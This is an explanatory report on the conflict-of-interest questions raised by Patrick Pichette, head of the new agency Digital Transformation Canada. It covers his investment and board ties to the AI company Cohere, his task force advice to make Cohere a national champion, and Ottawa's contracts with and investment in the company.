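# Patrick Pichette's ties to Cohere and the November 2026 hearing in Canada's House of Commons

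## Who is Patrick Pichette, and what does his agency do?

On 19 November 2026, a committee of Canada's House of Commons questioned Patrick Pichette, the head of a new federal technology agency, about his ties to the Toronto company Cohere. Cohere builds large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and sells AI software to businesses and governments. McIntyre reported in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (2026) that Pichette had sat on Cohere's board and been a partner at an investment firm that backs it, and that the government had announced in October that it would invest up to $1.6 billion in the company. Pichette's agency buys technology for the federal government and has instructions to use its purchases to help Canadian AI companies grow, so Conservative MPs wanted to know whether he stood to benefit.

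### The agency

The government launched Digital Transformation Canada (DTC) on 3 September 2026 and named Pichette its chief executive the same day. He reports to Joël Lightbound, the minister of government transformation, public works and procurement. DTC has a new name and mandate, and the Prime Minister's Office announced it as a new organisation, but most of it is Shared Services Canada, the department that ran the government's core information technology. The government added the Canadian Digital Service, a software team from Employment and Social Development Canada, along with some functions of the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for departments, and of Public Services and Procurement Canada, the main federal purchasing department.

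Mark Carney's Liberals proposed an Office of Digital Transformation during the spring 2025 election, more than a year before its launch (Hemmadi, *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*, 2026). The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, included it in the budget that November. He wanted the office to lead the adoption of AI across government, with an emphasis on "made-in-Canada sovereign AI tools" (tools under Canadian control), according to Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government*. He was also seeking $60 billion in savings over five years. Startups had long complained that selling to Ottawa took too much paperwork and that the process favoured large multinationals. Earlier programs to fix this had failed, or the government had cut them back.

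In June 2026 the government published a national AI strategy, AI for All, and promised in it to act as a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms. An anchor customer is a large early buyer whose orders give a young company steady revenue and a track record to show other buyers. Under the strategy, the digital transformation office would speed up the government's purchases from these firms.

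The government gave DTC three priorities at its launch. The first is to spread shared systems across departments, which should reduce duplication and cost and strengthen Canada's control over its own data. The second is to give public servants more modern and secure tools so that they spend less time on administration. The third is to direct federal buying so that Canadian digital and AI firms can test new products, bring them to market and grow.

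The purchasing priority distinguishes DTC from an ordinary IT department and is why its chief executive's holdings matter. An IT department looks for a product that does the job at a good price. DTC must also consider whether an order would help a Canadian supplier grow. That test is much looser, and two honest officials could apply it to the same contract and reach different conclusions.

The federal government buys close to $60 billion of goods and services a year. Before the merger, Shared Services Canada and Public Services and Procurement Canada together managed more than three quarters of that. DTC has absorbed all of Shared Services Canada but only selected functions of Public Services and Procurement Canada, so its share must be smaller.

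Some of the AI work was already under way. Shared Services Canada's *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (OGGO)* (2026), a set of briefing notes for a committee appearance in May, describes several projects that have since passed to DTC:

- CANChat, a chatbot for public servants that the department built itself and that keeps government data in Canada.
- Framework agreements (standing contracts that settle the terms in advance) with five Canadian vendors, for generative AI tools that work inside Microsoft's office software.
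- A planned "sovereign" AI platform for the whole government, which the department wanted to develop with Canadian AI companies, the Department of National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic spy agency.

These projects compete to some extent. A department that is happy with CANChat has less reason to pay a company for an AI assistant. So a decision to build in-house also affects Canadian AI firms, even though it doesn't name any of them.

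### The money

In the November 2026 federal budget, the government committed $1 billion over five years to a Government Transformation Fund (Pringle, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, 2026). The fund will pay for IT projects that improve services or make the public service more productive. The government also said it would introduce a Digital Transformation Canada Act and remained on track to shrink the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. To keep services going with fewer people, it would have to rely heavily on the software.

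The $1 billion is for projects, and it is small compared with the cost of running federal IT. The best guide to that cost is the last funding request Shared Services Canada made before the merger. The department asked Parliament for $2.36 billion for 2026-27, $128.6 million less than the year before, and expected another $1.06 billion in revenue. Spread evenly, the new fund comes to $200 million a year, between 8 and 9 per cent of that request.

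It may still matter more to Canadian AI companies than its size suggests, because new suppliers get in through new projects. It is unclear how much of it will go to them. In *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, a commentary for the Canadian Shield Institute, Osborne (2026) called the idea promising but noted that the government had given no further details of the projects.

DTC will also run fellowships that bring private-sector specialists, including experts in advanced AI, into government on short assignments. The Prime Minister's Office described the purpose as knowledge transfer that would leave the public service better able to evaluate, buy and deploy new technology. Pringle gives the cost as $17.6 million over five years, and Osborne gives $21.8 million. Either figure is about one-fiftieth of the cost of the fund. The program could repeat Pichette's difficulty many times on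 a smaller scale, because a fellow from an AI vendor would be advising on a market in which a past employer, and perhaps a future one, sells.

The government has continued to recruit from the technology industry since the hearing. On 3 December 2026 it hired an executive from Wealthsimple, an online financial services company, for a growing team that is trying to streamline technology across the public service, according to CTV News' *Ottawa taps Wealthsimple's chief tech officer to streamline government services* (2026). Pichette led Inovia's investment in Wealthsimple, but this is a coincidence and not evidence of how Ottawa chose the recruit. Canada's technology industry is small, so a venture capitalist who backed its better-known companies will often encounter people from them.

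### Pichette's career and terms

Pichette has spent more than 30 years in finance, technology and corporate management. A Rhodes Scholar, he worked at the consulting firm McKinsey and held senior posts at the telecommunications companies Sprint Canada and Bell Canada. He was chief financial officer of Google from 2008 to 2015, where he helped develop the structure of Alphabet, the holding company that now owns Google, and worked on mergers and acquisitions, according to Lexpert's *Ex-Google CFO Patrick Pichette to lead Digital Transformation Canada as chief executive*. He later chaired Twitter's board for a time, before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

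Pichette spent more than eight years as a partner at Inovia Capital, a Montreal venture capital firm, and headed its European office in London. Hemmadi reported that he led investments from Inovia's growth funds in Cohere, the travel company Hopper and Wealthsimple. He has also worked with startups on his own account as an investor, adviser and board member; Lexpert names Arctoris and LabGenius among them. He joined Cohere's board in 2025. That autumn he also served on the task force of more than two dozen people that advised the government on its AI strategy, and he used the position to urge Ottawa to back Cohere.

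BetaKit's *Feds appoint Patrick Pichette CEO of new digital transformation agency* reports that when the government announced his appointment, Inovia confirmed that he had resigned from the firm and given up all his board seats, and that any interest he still held in its funds would go into a blind trust. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the news on X and called Pichette "the perfect person to lead" the agency. Gomez reasonably argued that the scattered digital teams needed a single mandate. His praise was still awkward for an official whose job includes deciding what to buy from companies like Cohere.

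Pichette told the committee in November that he had taken the job for a salary of $1 a year. He said the government also gave him a stipend, which he plans to give to charity. CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026) reported his account but gave no figure for the stipend. The nominal salary goes some way toward answering the charge that he took the post for the pay, but it doesn't answer the charge MPs pressed, which concerned what he owns. If anything, it strengthens that charge a little, since any financial gain from his time in office would have to come through his investments.

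### Why Ottawa hires from outside

Pichette is one of several people Carney has brought in from outside the public service to run new agencies. Dawn Farrell, the chair of the pipeline company Trans Mountain, heads the Major Projects Office. Ana Bailão, a former Toronto city councillor, runs the housing agency Build Canada Homes. Doug Guzman, an executive at the Royal Bank of Canada, went to run the Defence Investment Agency. According to Hemmadi, in all four cases the government took a priority that several departments had shared, or one it thought Ottawa was handling badly, gave it to a new body and recruited a prominent executive to lead it.

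Explaining the appointment, Carney said that Pichette would bring "world-class expertise in digital transformation, innovation, and organisational change". Pichette's background also suits this job in particular, because DTC has to help Canadian technology companies sell to Ottawa and he spent eight years financing such companies. He will have heard from founders where federal purchasing goes wrong. A career official would know the rules better but would be less familiar with the sellers. One such official, Scott Jones, ran Shared Services Canada until the merger and is moving to lead the Communications Security Establishment.

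Outsiders pose two problems that career officials mostly do not. The first is that they may not stay. In September, Hemmadi noted reports that Guzman was about to step down out of frustration with government bureaucracy. The second is that they have a history of investments and loyalties in the industry they will deal with. Pichette gained both the experience that recommends him and the holdings that trouble his critics during his eight years at Inovia, so the government could not easily have found that experience without the holdings.

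### The Conservative objection

The Conservative Party attacked the appointment in September. In a statement, Leslyn Lewis, its critic for digital government and artificial intelligence, called DTC Carney's "13th new bureaucracy" and Pichette "a well-connected Liberal executive". She said that Pichette had made the maximum allowable donation to Carney's campaign for the Liberal leadership in early 2025. That claim comes from an opposing party, and Lewis gave neither a dollar amount nor an exact date. Hemmadi reported that Pichette spoke on a panel about the economy at the Liberal convention in Montreal in April 2026. Business figures speak at such events for many reasons, so his appearance does not establish that he is a party member or that a favour was owed.

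Lewis also raised Pichette's earlier career. Pichette was once a colleague at McKinsey of Dominic Barton, whom Carney had made chair of the agency Invest in Canada, and Lewis said that the Auditor General had found broken rules in 90 per cent of $200 million in federal contracts with McKinsey. Lewis did not allege that Pichette had anything to do with those contracts, so they have little bearing on him. Lewis also brought up Pichette's years on the board of the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation, including more than two as chair, and said that people had asked at the time about his role in securing a US$25,000 sponsorship from Google, then his employer. The sponsorship is more relevant here because Pichette held positions at both organisations at once, but Lewis reported only questions about it and no finding.

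Lewis's September statement contains two complaints, which call for different evidence. The first is patronage, that Pichette got the job because he was a friend of the party. A donation would be relevant to that but would not prove it, and his qualifications would plainly have put him on many lists of candidates. The second, which Lewis covered more briefly, is conflict of interest. Lewis said Pichette was coming from a venture capital firm that makes its money from AI and software startups, which raised "important questions", but named neither Inovia nor Cohere. Conservative MPs took up this second complaint in November, after the government had announced its investment in Cohere.

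An official has a conflict of interest when they could use public power to further a private interest, either their own or that of someone close to them. In this everyday sense (the federal statute has its own tests), an official can have a conflict without having done anything wrong, and the usual response is to manage it before a decision comes up.

Pichette has offered two ways of doing so. The first is recusal, which means standing aside from a discussion, decision or vote because of a conflict of interest. He has said he will leave government business involving Cohere to DTC's chief operating officer. The second is a blind trust, in which a trustee manages an official's assets without the official directing the trades or learning of them. Inovia mentioned such a trust when he was appointed. At the hearing eleven weeks later, Pichette said he was still setting it up.

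## What were his ties to Cohere, and what did he ask Ottawa to do for it?

The blind trust will hold whatever interest Pichette still has in the funds of Inovia, which has been an investor in Cohere since 2023. Pichette also sat on Cohere's board for about a year, and while he was an Inovia partner he advised the federal government to give the company contracts worth billions of dollars. Any financial interest he still has matters more than the positions he gave up, because such an interest can last for years after a partner leaves the firm.

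### Inovia's investment

Steve Woods, another partner at Inovia, brought Cohere to the firm. He had met Nick Frosst, one of Cohere's founders, at Google, and began following the company after joining Inovia in July 2021, according to Inovia's *About Cohere*. In November 2022 Woods and a colleague, Kory Jeffrey, suggested that Inovia lead Cohere's next financing, and a term sheet (the outline of a deal) was signed by January 2023. The round raised US$270 million. The other investors included Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce Ventures, according to *Cohere raises US$270M Series C led by Inovia* (Hemmadi, 2023). Woods joined Cohere's board at that time, according to Inovia's *Investing in Cohere*.

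Inovia invested again in July 2024, when Cohere raised US$500 million. It then co-led a third financing with another Canadian firm, Radical Ventures. Hemmadi (2025) reported that round on 14 August 2025 in *Cohere raises US$500M at US$6.8B valuation*. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms that the others accept, so leading a round takes more conviction than joining one.

Accounts of the 2025 financing differ on the date and valuation because it closed in two stages. In September, the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management put in another US$100 million. That brought the valuation to about US$7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

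Sources differ on Pichette's part in Inovia's investments in Cohere. Hemmadi credited him with leading the investment from Inovia's growth funds, but Inovia's page names only Woods, Jeffrey and Noah Nagle as its team. Both may be right, since Woods and Jeffrey evidently found the company and arranged the 2023 deal, while Pichette spoke for Inovia when it co-led the 2025 round. Inovia may also have edited its page after he left. He seems to have had a leading role in 2025, but his part in the two earlier investments is uncertain.

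Inovia stayed involved after his departure, and was among the investors in the October 2026 round that Ottawa also joined.

### The board seat

When Cohere announced the 2025 financing, it described Pichette as a partner at Inovia "who will be joining Cohere's Board of Directors" but gave no start date. Pichette told MPs that he served from 2025 until September 2026, so his term lasted just under 13 months at most.

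Directors approve a company's budget and major financings, and they see financial information that outsiders do not. Canadian law requires them to act in the company's best interests, even when an investor put them on the board. Pichette therefore had this duty to Cohere whether or not he stood to make any money, and it largely ended when he resigned.

Pichette still knew about the company's affairs after he left its board. A director would normally know about talks on a large new investment, and Pichette acknowledged at the hearing that, before he took the federal job, he had known of Cohere's discussions with the government. The government announced its investment only about a month after he left, so his information had little time to go out of date.

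### How a venture partner makes money

A venture capital firm raises a fund, mostly from outside investors such as pension funds, banks and wealthy families. It uses the fund to buy shares in young companies and tries to sell the shares at a profit over about ten years. The firm charges its investors an annual fee, often about 2 per cent of the fund, to cover salaries and expenses. The partners' larger rewards depend on how well the companies do.

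Partners usually invest some of their own money in the fund and earn a return on it alongside the other investors. They also divide the "carried interest", the share of the fund's profits that the firm keeps. This share is usually 20 per cent, and in most funds the partners collect it only after the outside investors have got their money back. A partner may also own shares in one of the companies directly, either as a personal investment or as pay for serving on its board. Some partners own part of the venture firm itself.

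Suppose a $300 million fund buys shares in a company for $30 million and later sells them for $150 million, while its other investments break even. The profit is $120 million, and the partners keep $24 million of it as carried interest. A partner entitled to a tenth of that gets $2.4 million without having risked any money. If the partner had also supplied 1 per cent of the fund, or $3 million, they would receive about $1 million of the remaining profit. If they had also bought $100,000 of the company's shares directly at the price the fund paid, those shares would be worth $500,000.

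Carried interest is the reward most likely to complicate a move into government. Partners typically earn their right to it over several years, and they usually keep what they have earned when they leave. Because the calculation often covers the whole fund, one very successful company can determine whether the partners receive any carried interest. A former partner can therefore stand to gain a lot from a single company's success without owning a share in it.

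None of this produces cash until the fund sells its shares. The first stage of Cohere's 2025 financing consisted entirely of newly issued shares, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*, so the money went to the company and not to existing shareholders. Inovia's earlier shares may have become more valuable on paper, but the firm did not sell them in that stage.

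### What is known about his holdings

Pichette still has some financial interest in Inovia. CP24 reported that he described himself to the committee as a "passive shareholder". The phrase could mean shares in the venture firm, money in its funds or, loosely, a right to carried interest. Inovia's statement to BetaKit in September covered "any remaining interest" in its funds, without giving an amount or confirming that there was one.

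It also matters which of Inovia's funds Pichette has an interest in, because an interest in one that never bought Cohere shares would gain nothing from Cohere's success. If the investment came from the growth funds, as Hemmadi reported, what matters is whether he has a share in those. It would be unusual for a partner who led investments from a fund to have no claim on its profits, but that is an inference from industry practice, and neither Pichette nor Inovia appears to have confirmed that he has such a claim.

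It is also unclear whether he ever held Cohere shares or options in his own name. Companies often give options to independent directors, but a director who represents a venture firm often receives none or has to pass the benefit to the firm. His board seat alone therefore doesn't show that he was paid in shares.

The size of Inovia's stake is also unclear. The three financings between 2023 and August 2025 raised US$1.27 billion in total, but neither Inovia's history of the investment nor Cohere's 2025 announcement shows how much of that Inovia invested.

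Cohere's 2025 round valued it at US$7 billion, or about $9.7 billion in Canadian money at the exchange rate BetaKit used in August 2025. McIntyre put the valuation after the October 2026 financing at $35.7 billion. If that figure includes the $7 billion Cohere planned to raise, and if the company issued few other shares between the two rounds, a holding from the 2025 round roughly tripled in value in a little over a year. For Pichette, that could mean a great deal of money or very little, depending on terms that are not public.

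### The task force

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, named Pichette to the AI Strategy Task Force on 26 September 2025, six weeks after Cohere announced that he would join its board. The group had 30 days to propose ideas for a new national strategy. It began with 26 members, according to *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders* (Hemmadi, 2025). Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student, and Sarah Ryan, a researcher at the Canadian Union of Public Employees, brought the final list to 28.

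Another adviser, Joelle Pineau, had a more direct link to Cohere as its chief AI officer. The company had announced her hiring in the same August statement that named Pichette as a future director. Two of the 28 advisers therefore had close ties to Cohere, which stood to gain from the strategy.

Each member took a theme and consulted their own professional network about it. *AI Strategy Task Force*, a page from ISED, the federal industry department, lists Pineau under safety and public trust, and Pichette under "Scaling our champions and attracting investment". This counts in his favour, because the government had asked a venture capitalist how to build up Canadian champions and could hardly have been surprised when he recommended a company he had invested in.

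An open letter at the time criticized the number of industry members in the group and the short deadline, and it led to a rival public consultation, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Executives and investors know things about selling AI that civil servants and academics may not. But many of those in the group had companies that would benefit from the policies they were recommending, so Pichette was far from the only member with a conflict of interest.

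### What he asked for

Pichette's submission dates from November 2025, and the fullest published account of it is *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (Hemmadi, 2026). Pichette wanted the government to declare Cohere Canada's "national LLM [large language model] champion, and fuel it with large-revenue contracts". He proposed deals worth more than $1 billion each for the public service and for defence. He suggested the Canada Revenue Agency and Employment and Social Development Canada as likely users, saying they could deliver services faster with Cohere's technology.

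These were very large sums for a company of Cohere's size. In August 2025 its revenue was running at just over US$100 million a year, and it expected to double that by the end of the year, BetaKit reported. One $1 billion contract was worth about US$725 million at the time. Hemmadi doesn't say how long the contracts would run, but over five years, for example, one would have brought in around US$145 million a year, more than Cohere was then earning from all its customers.

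He argued that Canada should follow the example of other countries. American investors, he said, had "overcapitalized" their companies to show that they would outlast the competition, and then used their connections in Washington and big business to win them important contracts. His argument has some merit, because training language models is expensive and large customers may hesitate to rely on a supplier that could run out of money. A big government order would bring in revenue and reassure other buyers. Cohere also had few Canadian rivals that built large models of their own, so an adviser with no stake in the company might have named it too.

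Still, the argument describes investors using political connections to win business for companies they own, and Pichette, an investor, made a recommendation to a government about a company his firm partly owned. The argument also leaves out that a government buyer that has publicly named its champion has less power to bargain over price and will find it awkward to switch if another supplier's models turn out to be better.

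Pichette's second proposal would have helped his industry more broadly. He wanted Ottawa to require Canada's eight largest pension funds to each put 1 per cent of their assets for the next five years into a new venture fund for "deep tech" (companies built on difficult science or engineering). Later, they would have to allocate 5 per cent of their capital to national technology priorities and "next-generation industries". The eight funds together manage more than $2 trillion, so 1 per cent is over $20 billion.

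Two of those pension funds, the Public Sector Pension Investment Board and the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan, had already invested in Cohere voluntarily, in the round that Inovia co-led in August 2025. A requirement to invest could conflict with pension managers' duty to act in the interests of retirees, which may not match the government's industrial policy. A requirement would also make it easier for companies like Cohere to raise money, and probably for venture firms like Inovia to sell their holdings at a good price.

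His third suggestion was that Canada try to become the world's cheapest safe location for data centres serving countries concerned about control of their AI and data. Cohere would presumably benefit from cheaper computing, but so would its competitors, so this proposal raises much less of a conflict of interest.

### How other members' advice compared

Support for national champions was common on the task force. Michael Serbinis, chief executive of the health technology company League, proposed naming a handful of "Canadian global champions" that would get guaranteed government contracts and investment from a new public fund. James Neufeld, who runs the crisis-alert company Samdesk, wanted Ottawa to pick a few AI firms for defence work and help them export to NATO allies. Louis Têtu, executive chairman of the software company Coveo, also called for backing homegrown champions, according to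 BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*.

These men ran or chaired companies that might have qualified, so they had interests of their own. Pichette's proposal differed in that he named the winner at the start. Under the Serbinis plan, a council that included business leaders would set criteria for companies to meet. Business leaders could bend the criteria to suit themselves, but rivals could at least try to meet them or challenge them. Hemmadi described Pichette's proposal as "an even narrower selection" than the others.

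The gap looks smaller in BetaKit's account, which summarized Pichette as recommending champions "such as" Cohere and so left room for other companies. Both accounts could be accurate if he wanted one champion for language models and others elsewhere in the industry. But the passage Hemmadi quoted is specific about Cohere, and being named a champion in another field would not help a company that builds language models.

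Other members wanted to help Canadian firms without choosing among them in advance. Sonia Sennik, who heads the startup program Creative Destruction Lab, favoured government purchases over grants, and Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, wanted purchasing rules to prioritize Canadian-made and Canadian-owned AI tools. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposed setting ambitious public goals, such as a tenfold cut in the wait between referral and treatment for patients. Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, thought Canada should concentrate on AI applications, where it already had some advantages. That advice seems at odds with building the strategy around a company that develops the underlying models.

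BetaKit selected about three ideas from each member. Pineau's were support for open-source technology, work on public distrust of AI, and "data trusts" that would let others use private data under controls. None was a request for contracts for Cohere, though her submission may have contained other proposals, and her theme was safety rather than champions. The two published accounts suggest that Cohere's investor lobbied for the company much more openly than Pineau, its executive, did.

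It is hard to say how much influence Pichette had. The government published its summary of the advice on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The main themes in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* include purchasing from Canadian firms and building a domestic market for their products, but they don't include choosing a single champion for language models. On the day the task force was named, before Pichette had submitted anything, Solomon had already promised to buy Canadian AI tools for the public service and the military. The later federal investment in Cohere is broadly consistent with Pichette's advice, but that doesn't show that his memo caused it.

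### Did he disclose his interest?

It is unclear whether task force members had to declare their interests. The ISED page lists each member's position and theme but does not mention declarations, though the department could have collected them privately.

An ordinary reader could see Pineau's connection to Cohere from the official list, which gives her title as the company's chief AI officer. But the list describes Pichette only as a general partner at Inovia Capital. To spot his connection, a reader would have to know that Inovia was a major investor in Cohere and that he was about to join, or had just joined, the company's board.

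The published accounts do not show whether he disclosed the tie in his submission. Hemmadi mentioned Inovia's investment when describing the recommendation, and BetaKit added "a Cohere investor" beside his name, but both descriptions are the journalists' own.

Cohere had announced his connection in August 2025, so the officials who chose him probably knew about it. But the memo should still have disclosed it, if only in a sentence at the top, so that public servants reading the 32 submissions, or citizens reading them later, could judge the advice without having to look up an adviser's investments.

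### Timeline

- **14 August 2025:** Cohere announces a US$500 million financing co-led by Inovia, at a valuation of US$6.8 billion, and says Pichette will join its board.
- **24 September 2025:** Bloomberg reports the second stage of the financing, which takes the valuation to about US$7 billion.
- **26 September 2025:** Solomon names Pichette and Pineau to the AI Strategy Task Force.
- **November 2025:** Pichette recommends that Ottawa make Cohere its national LLM champion.
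- **2 February 2026:** The government publishes its summary of the task force's advice.
- **3 September 2026:** The government appoints Pichette to run DTC. He leaves Cohere's board that month.

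## What has the federal government done for Cohere?

The federal government began supporting Cohere almost a year before Pichette recommended the company as a national champion in his November 2025 submission. By then, the government had promised Cohere $240 million, two ministers had signed an agreement to explore using its products, and a third had publicly pledged to make it a champion. The government made its largest commitment on 29 October 2026, eight weeks after Pichette took charge of DTC, when it said it would buy a stake in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion.

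### The $240 million

On 6 December 2024, Chrystia Freeland, then the finance minister, announced up to $240 million to help Cohere secure a new data centre in Canada. It was the first award under the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, a $2 billion plan to expand Canada's computing power for AI. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), the money came from the $700 million set aside to attract private investment in data centres. Cohere could receive about a third of that amount. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, was already talking about "Canadian champions".

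Champagne's successor, Anita Anand, announced the final agreement on 20 March 2025. The Government of Canada (2025) put the cost of Cohere's whole project at $725 million and expected the data centre to open that year.

The federal grants database classes the money as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution" in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's entry, *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*. Cohere would have to repay part of it if certain conditions were met, but the entry does not list them. The government did not buy shares with the money, though ministers called it an investment. The agreement dates from 10 March 2025, four days before Carney became prime minister, and runs until 2049.

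Cohere's partner in the data centre was CoreWeave, an American cloud computing firm, as the company confirmed in BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. At the House ethics committee in the first half of 2026, Conservative MP Michael Cooper said Cohere had passed the whole $240 million to CoreWeave, and he asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whether the government had known it would. Solomon did not answer directly, but said the investment "was in a Canadian company" with Canadian jobs and intellectual property, and that it was not the government's place to tell chief executives how to run a business, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

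Cooper exaggerated in saying the money had "no strings attached", since part of it may be repayable. But the complaint about sovereignty is a good one. A data centre in Canada gives Canadian firms computing power close to home, but if an American company operates it, American authorities can sometimes compel that company to hand over data it holds abroad. Cooper also named a Canadian firm, eStruxture, that had built 14 data centres and might have done the work.

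### The memorandum and Joly's pledge

Solomon and Joël Lightbound, the procurement minister, signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on 19 August 2025, five days after the company announced that Pichette would join its board. Pichette now reports to Lightbound.

Under the memorandum, the government and Cohere would look for ways to use AI in the public service and to build up Canada's ability to use and export it, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The memorandum was non-binding and came with no money. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (2025) quotes Solomon's spokesperson describing the next step as "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's tools.

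The memorandum may still have helped Cohere win business. Mark Schaan, a senior official at ISED, told the House science committee that these memorandums were "a signalling mechanism" to show other departments and the industry that a company had strategic value. Tony Baldinelli, a Conservative MP, called the explanation "great government-speak", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*. But it means that an official choosing between two AI products would know that two ministers had endorsed the maker of one of them.

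The same two ministers also agreed to a similar memorandum with the software company Coveo that December, as the Government of Canada's *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation* (2025) shows.

Federally owned lenders also invested in Cohere, well before Carney announced that Canada had a stake. The Business Development Bank of Canada joined the 2025 round on 24 September, and Export Development Canada, which finances exporters, was already a backer, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers*. Both lenders make their own investment decisions, so their investments aren't evidence of a cabinet plan.

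That same week Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, closed a Montreal AI conference by promising, "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion." Her reason was that Canada needed economic growth and that AI was "all about economic growth". Soltys (2025), who reported the speech, remarked that governments are generally bad at picking winners.

Solomon named Pichette to the AI Strategy Task Force in the same week as Joly's speech. An adviser who read the news would already have known which company the government favoured, so Pichette's submission can't have been the origin of the idea. He added a price and proposed very large contracts as the method.

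### Pilots and contracts

Departments had started trying Cohere's products before any of this. The Communications Security Establishment, the electronic spy agency, had bought Cohere's services before mid-2025, according to The Logic's *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal*. In May 2025, four departments began testing ParlBrief, an application ISED built to summarize parliamentary committee meetings. It used a Cohere model to write the summaries, an OpenAI model to transcribe the audio and a model from the French company Mistral to assess the tone.

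ISED estimated that ParlBrief would save 520 hours of staff time a year. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Federal departments test AI tool to help monitor what Parliament is doing* that the department paid Cohere nothing at that stage because the tests fell within the limits of a free trial. The department had also designed the application so that it could easily replace one model with another, a sensible choice that does little to commit it to Cohere.

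Also in May 2025, Cohere held a full-day workshop at ISED to demonstrate North, its platform for workplace AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). ISED's IT unit then tested North and a competing in-house platform, The Logic reported. Paid contracts followed, starting in November. The table draws on Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details* and on *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, an award notice from PSPC, the federal purchasing department.

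| Buyer | Product | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Services Canada | Models for CANChat, the public service chatbot | 6 November 2025 to 5 November 2026 | $339,000 |
| Shared Services Canada | Software licences and maintenance | 13 March 2026 to 12 March 2027 | $1,356,000 |
| PSPC, for ISED | North | 31 March 2026 to 30 March 2027 | $965,790 |

The three contracts total $2.66 million. Pichette had proposed two deals worth more than $1 billion each, so the contracts amount to less than 0.2 per cent of what he asked for. The first contract dates from the same month as his submission, and officials must have been working on it earlier. The other two came after his advice and about five months before his appointment.

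The ISED contract is the most significant of the three. It covers up to 1,400 of the department's roughly 5,900 employees, according to *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026). If all 1,400 use it, it costs about $690 per person a year. Cohere's head of Canadian public-sector business called the project a "technical blueprint" for the rest of the government. At the same price, licences for all of the roughly 350,000 federal public servants would cost about $240 million a year, and one of Pichette's $1 billion contracts would pay for about four years. The government would presumably negotiate a bulk discount.

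Officials awarded all three contracts without competition, citing Cohere's exclusive rights to what they were buying. This is a common justification for software licences, and no rival can sell a licence for North. But it means that departments effectively choose a supplier earlier, when they decide what they need and which products to test. An official could steer business to a supplier at that stage without signing a contract.

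DTC has taken over Shared Services Canada's work, so it will presumably have to decide whether to renew the $1,356,000 contract in March 2027. The CANChat contract was due to expire two weeks before Pichette appeared in front of MPs. It is unclear whether the agency extended it.

### The June 2026 strategy

Carney launched the AI for All strategy on 4 June 2026, about seven months after Pichette's submission and three months before his appointment. Its promise that Ottawa would be an "anchor customer" resembles Pichette's advice about contracts, but the promise covers Canadian AI companies in general and includes no dollar figure for Cohere.

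Cohere still had more to gain than most companies. According to Hemmadi and Osman (2026), in *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*, the government proposed to treat foundation models (the large, general-purpose models on which other AI products run) as "strategic assets" and to help export them. Its two examples of Canadian developers were Cohere and LawZero, a Montreal non-profit. The industry survey in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* mentions only "a foundation model firm", in the singular. For now, a policy of buying from such firms and helping them export mainly benefits Cohere.

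The strategy also included a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund that could take shares in companies, a change from the grants or loan-like financing Ottawa had usually given technology firms. Arvind Gupta, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had served on the task force, told Hemmadi and Osman that the fund could work if the government invested alongside experienced venture capital firms and did not try to pick winners itself. Five months later, the government invested alongside such firms, but in a company its ministers had picked a year earlier.

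### The October 2026 deal

Carney announced the investment in Montreal on the first day of a summit with the European Union. The government committed to buying up to $1.6 billion of equity on what Carney called a "commercial basis", meaning that it expects a return. Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV), a federally owned company that manages investments for the government, negotiated the deal. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) describes the purchase as probably Ottawa's largest ever equity investment in a single private technology company. It is more than three times the size of the new growth fund, which is supposed to serve many companies.

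The money is part of a financing that Cohere said "could reach" $7 billion, according to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is leading the round. *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada's government takes a stake* (McIntyre, 2026) lists Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital as new investors, and Inovia, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures as returning ones.

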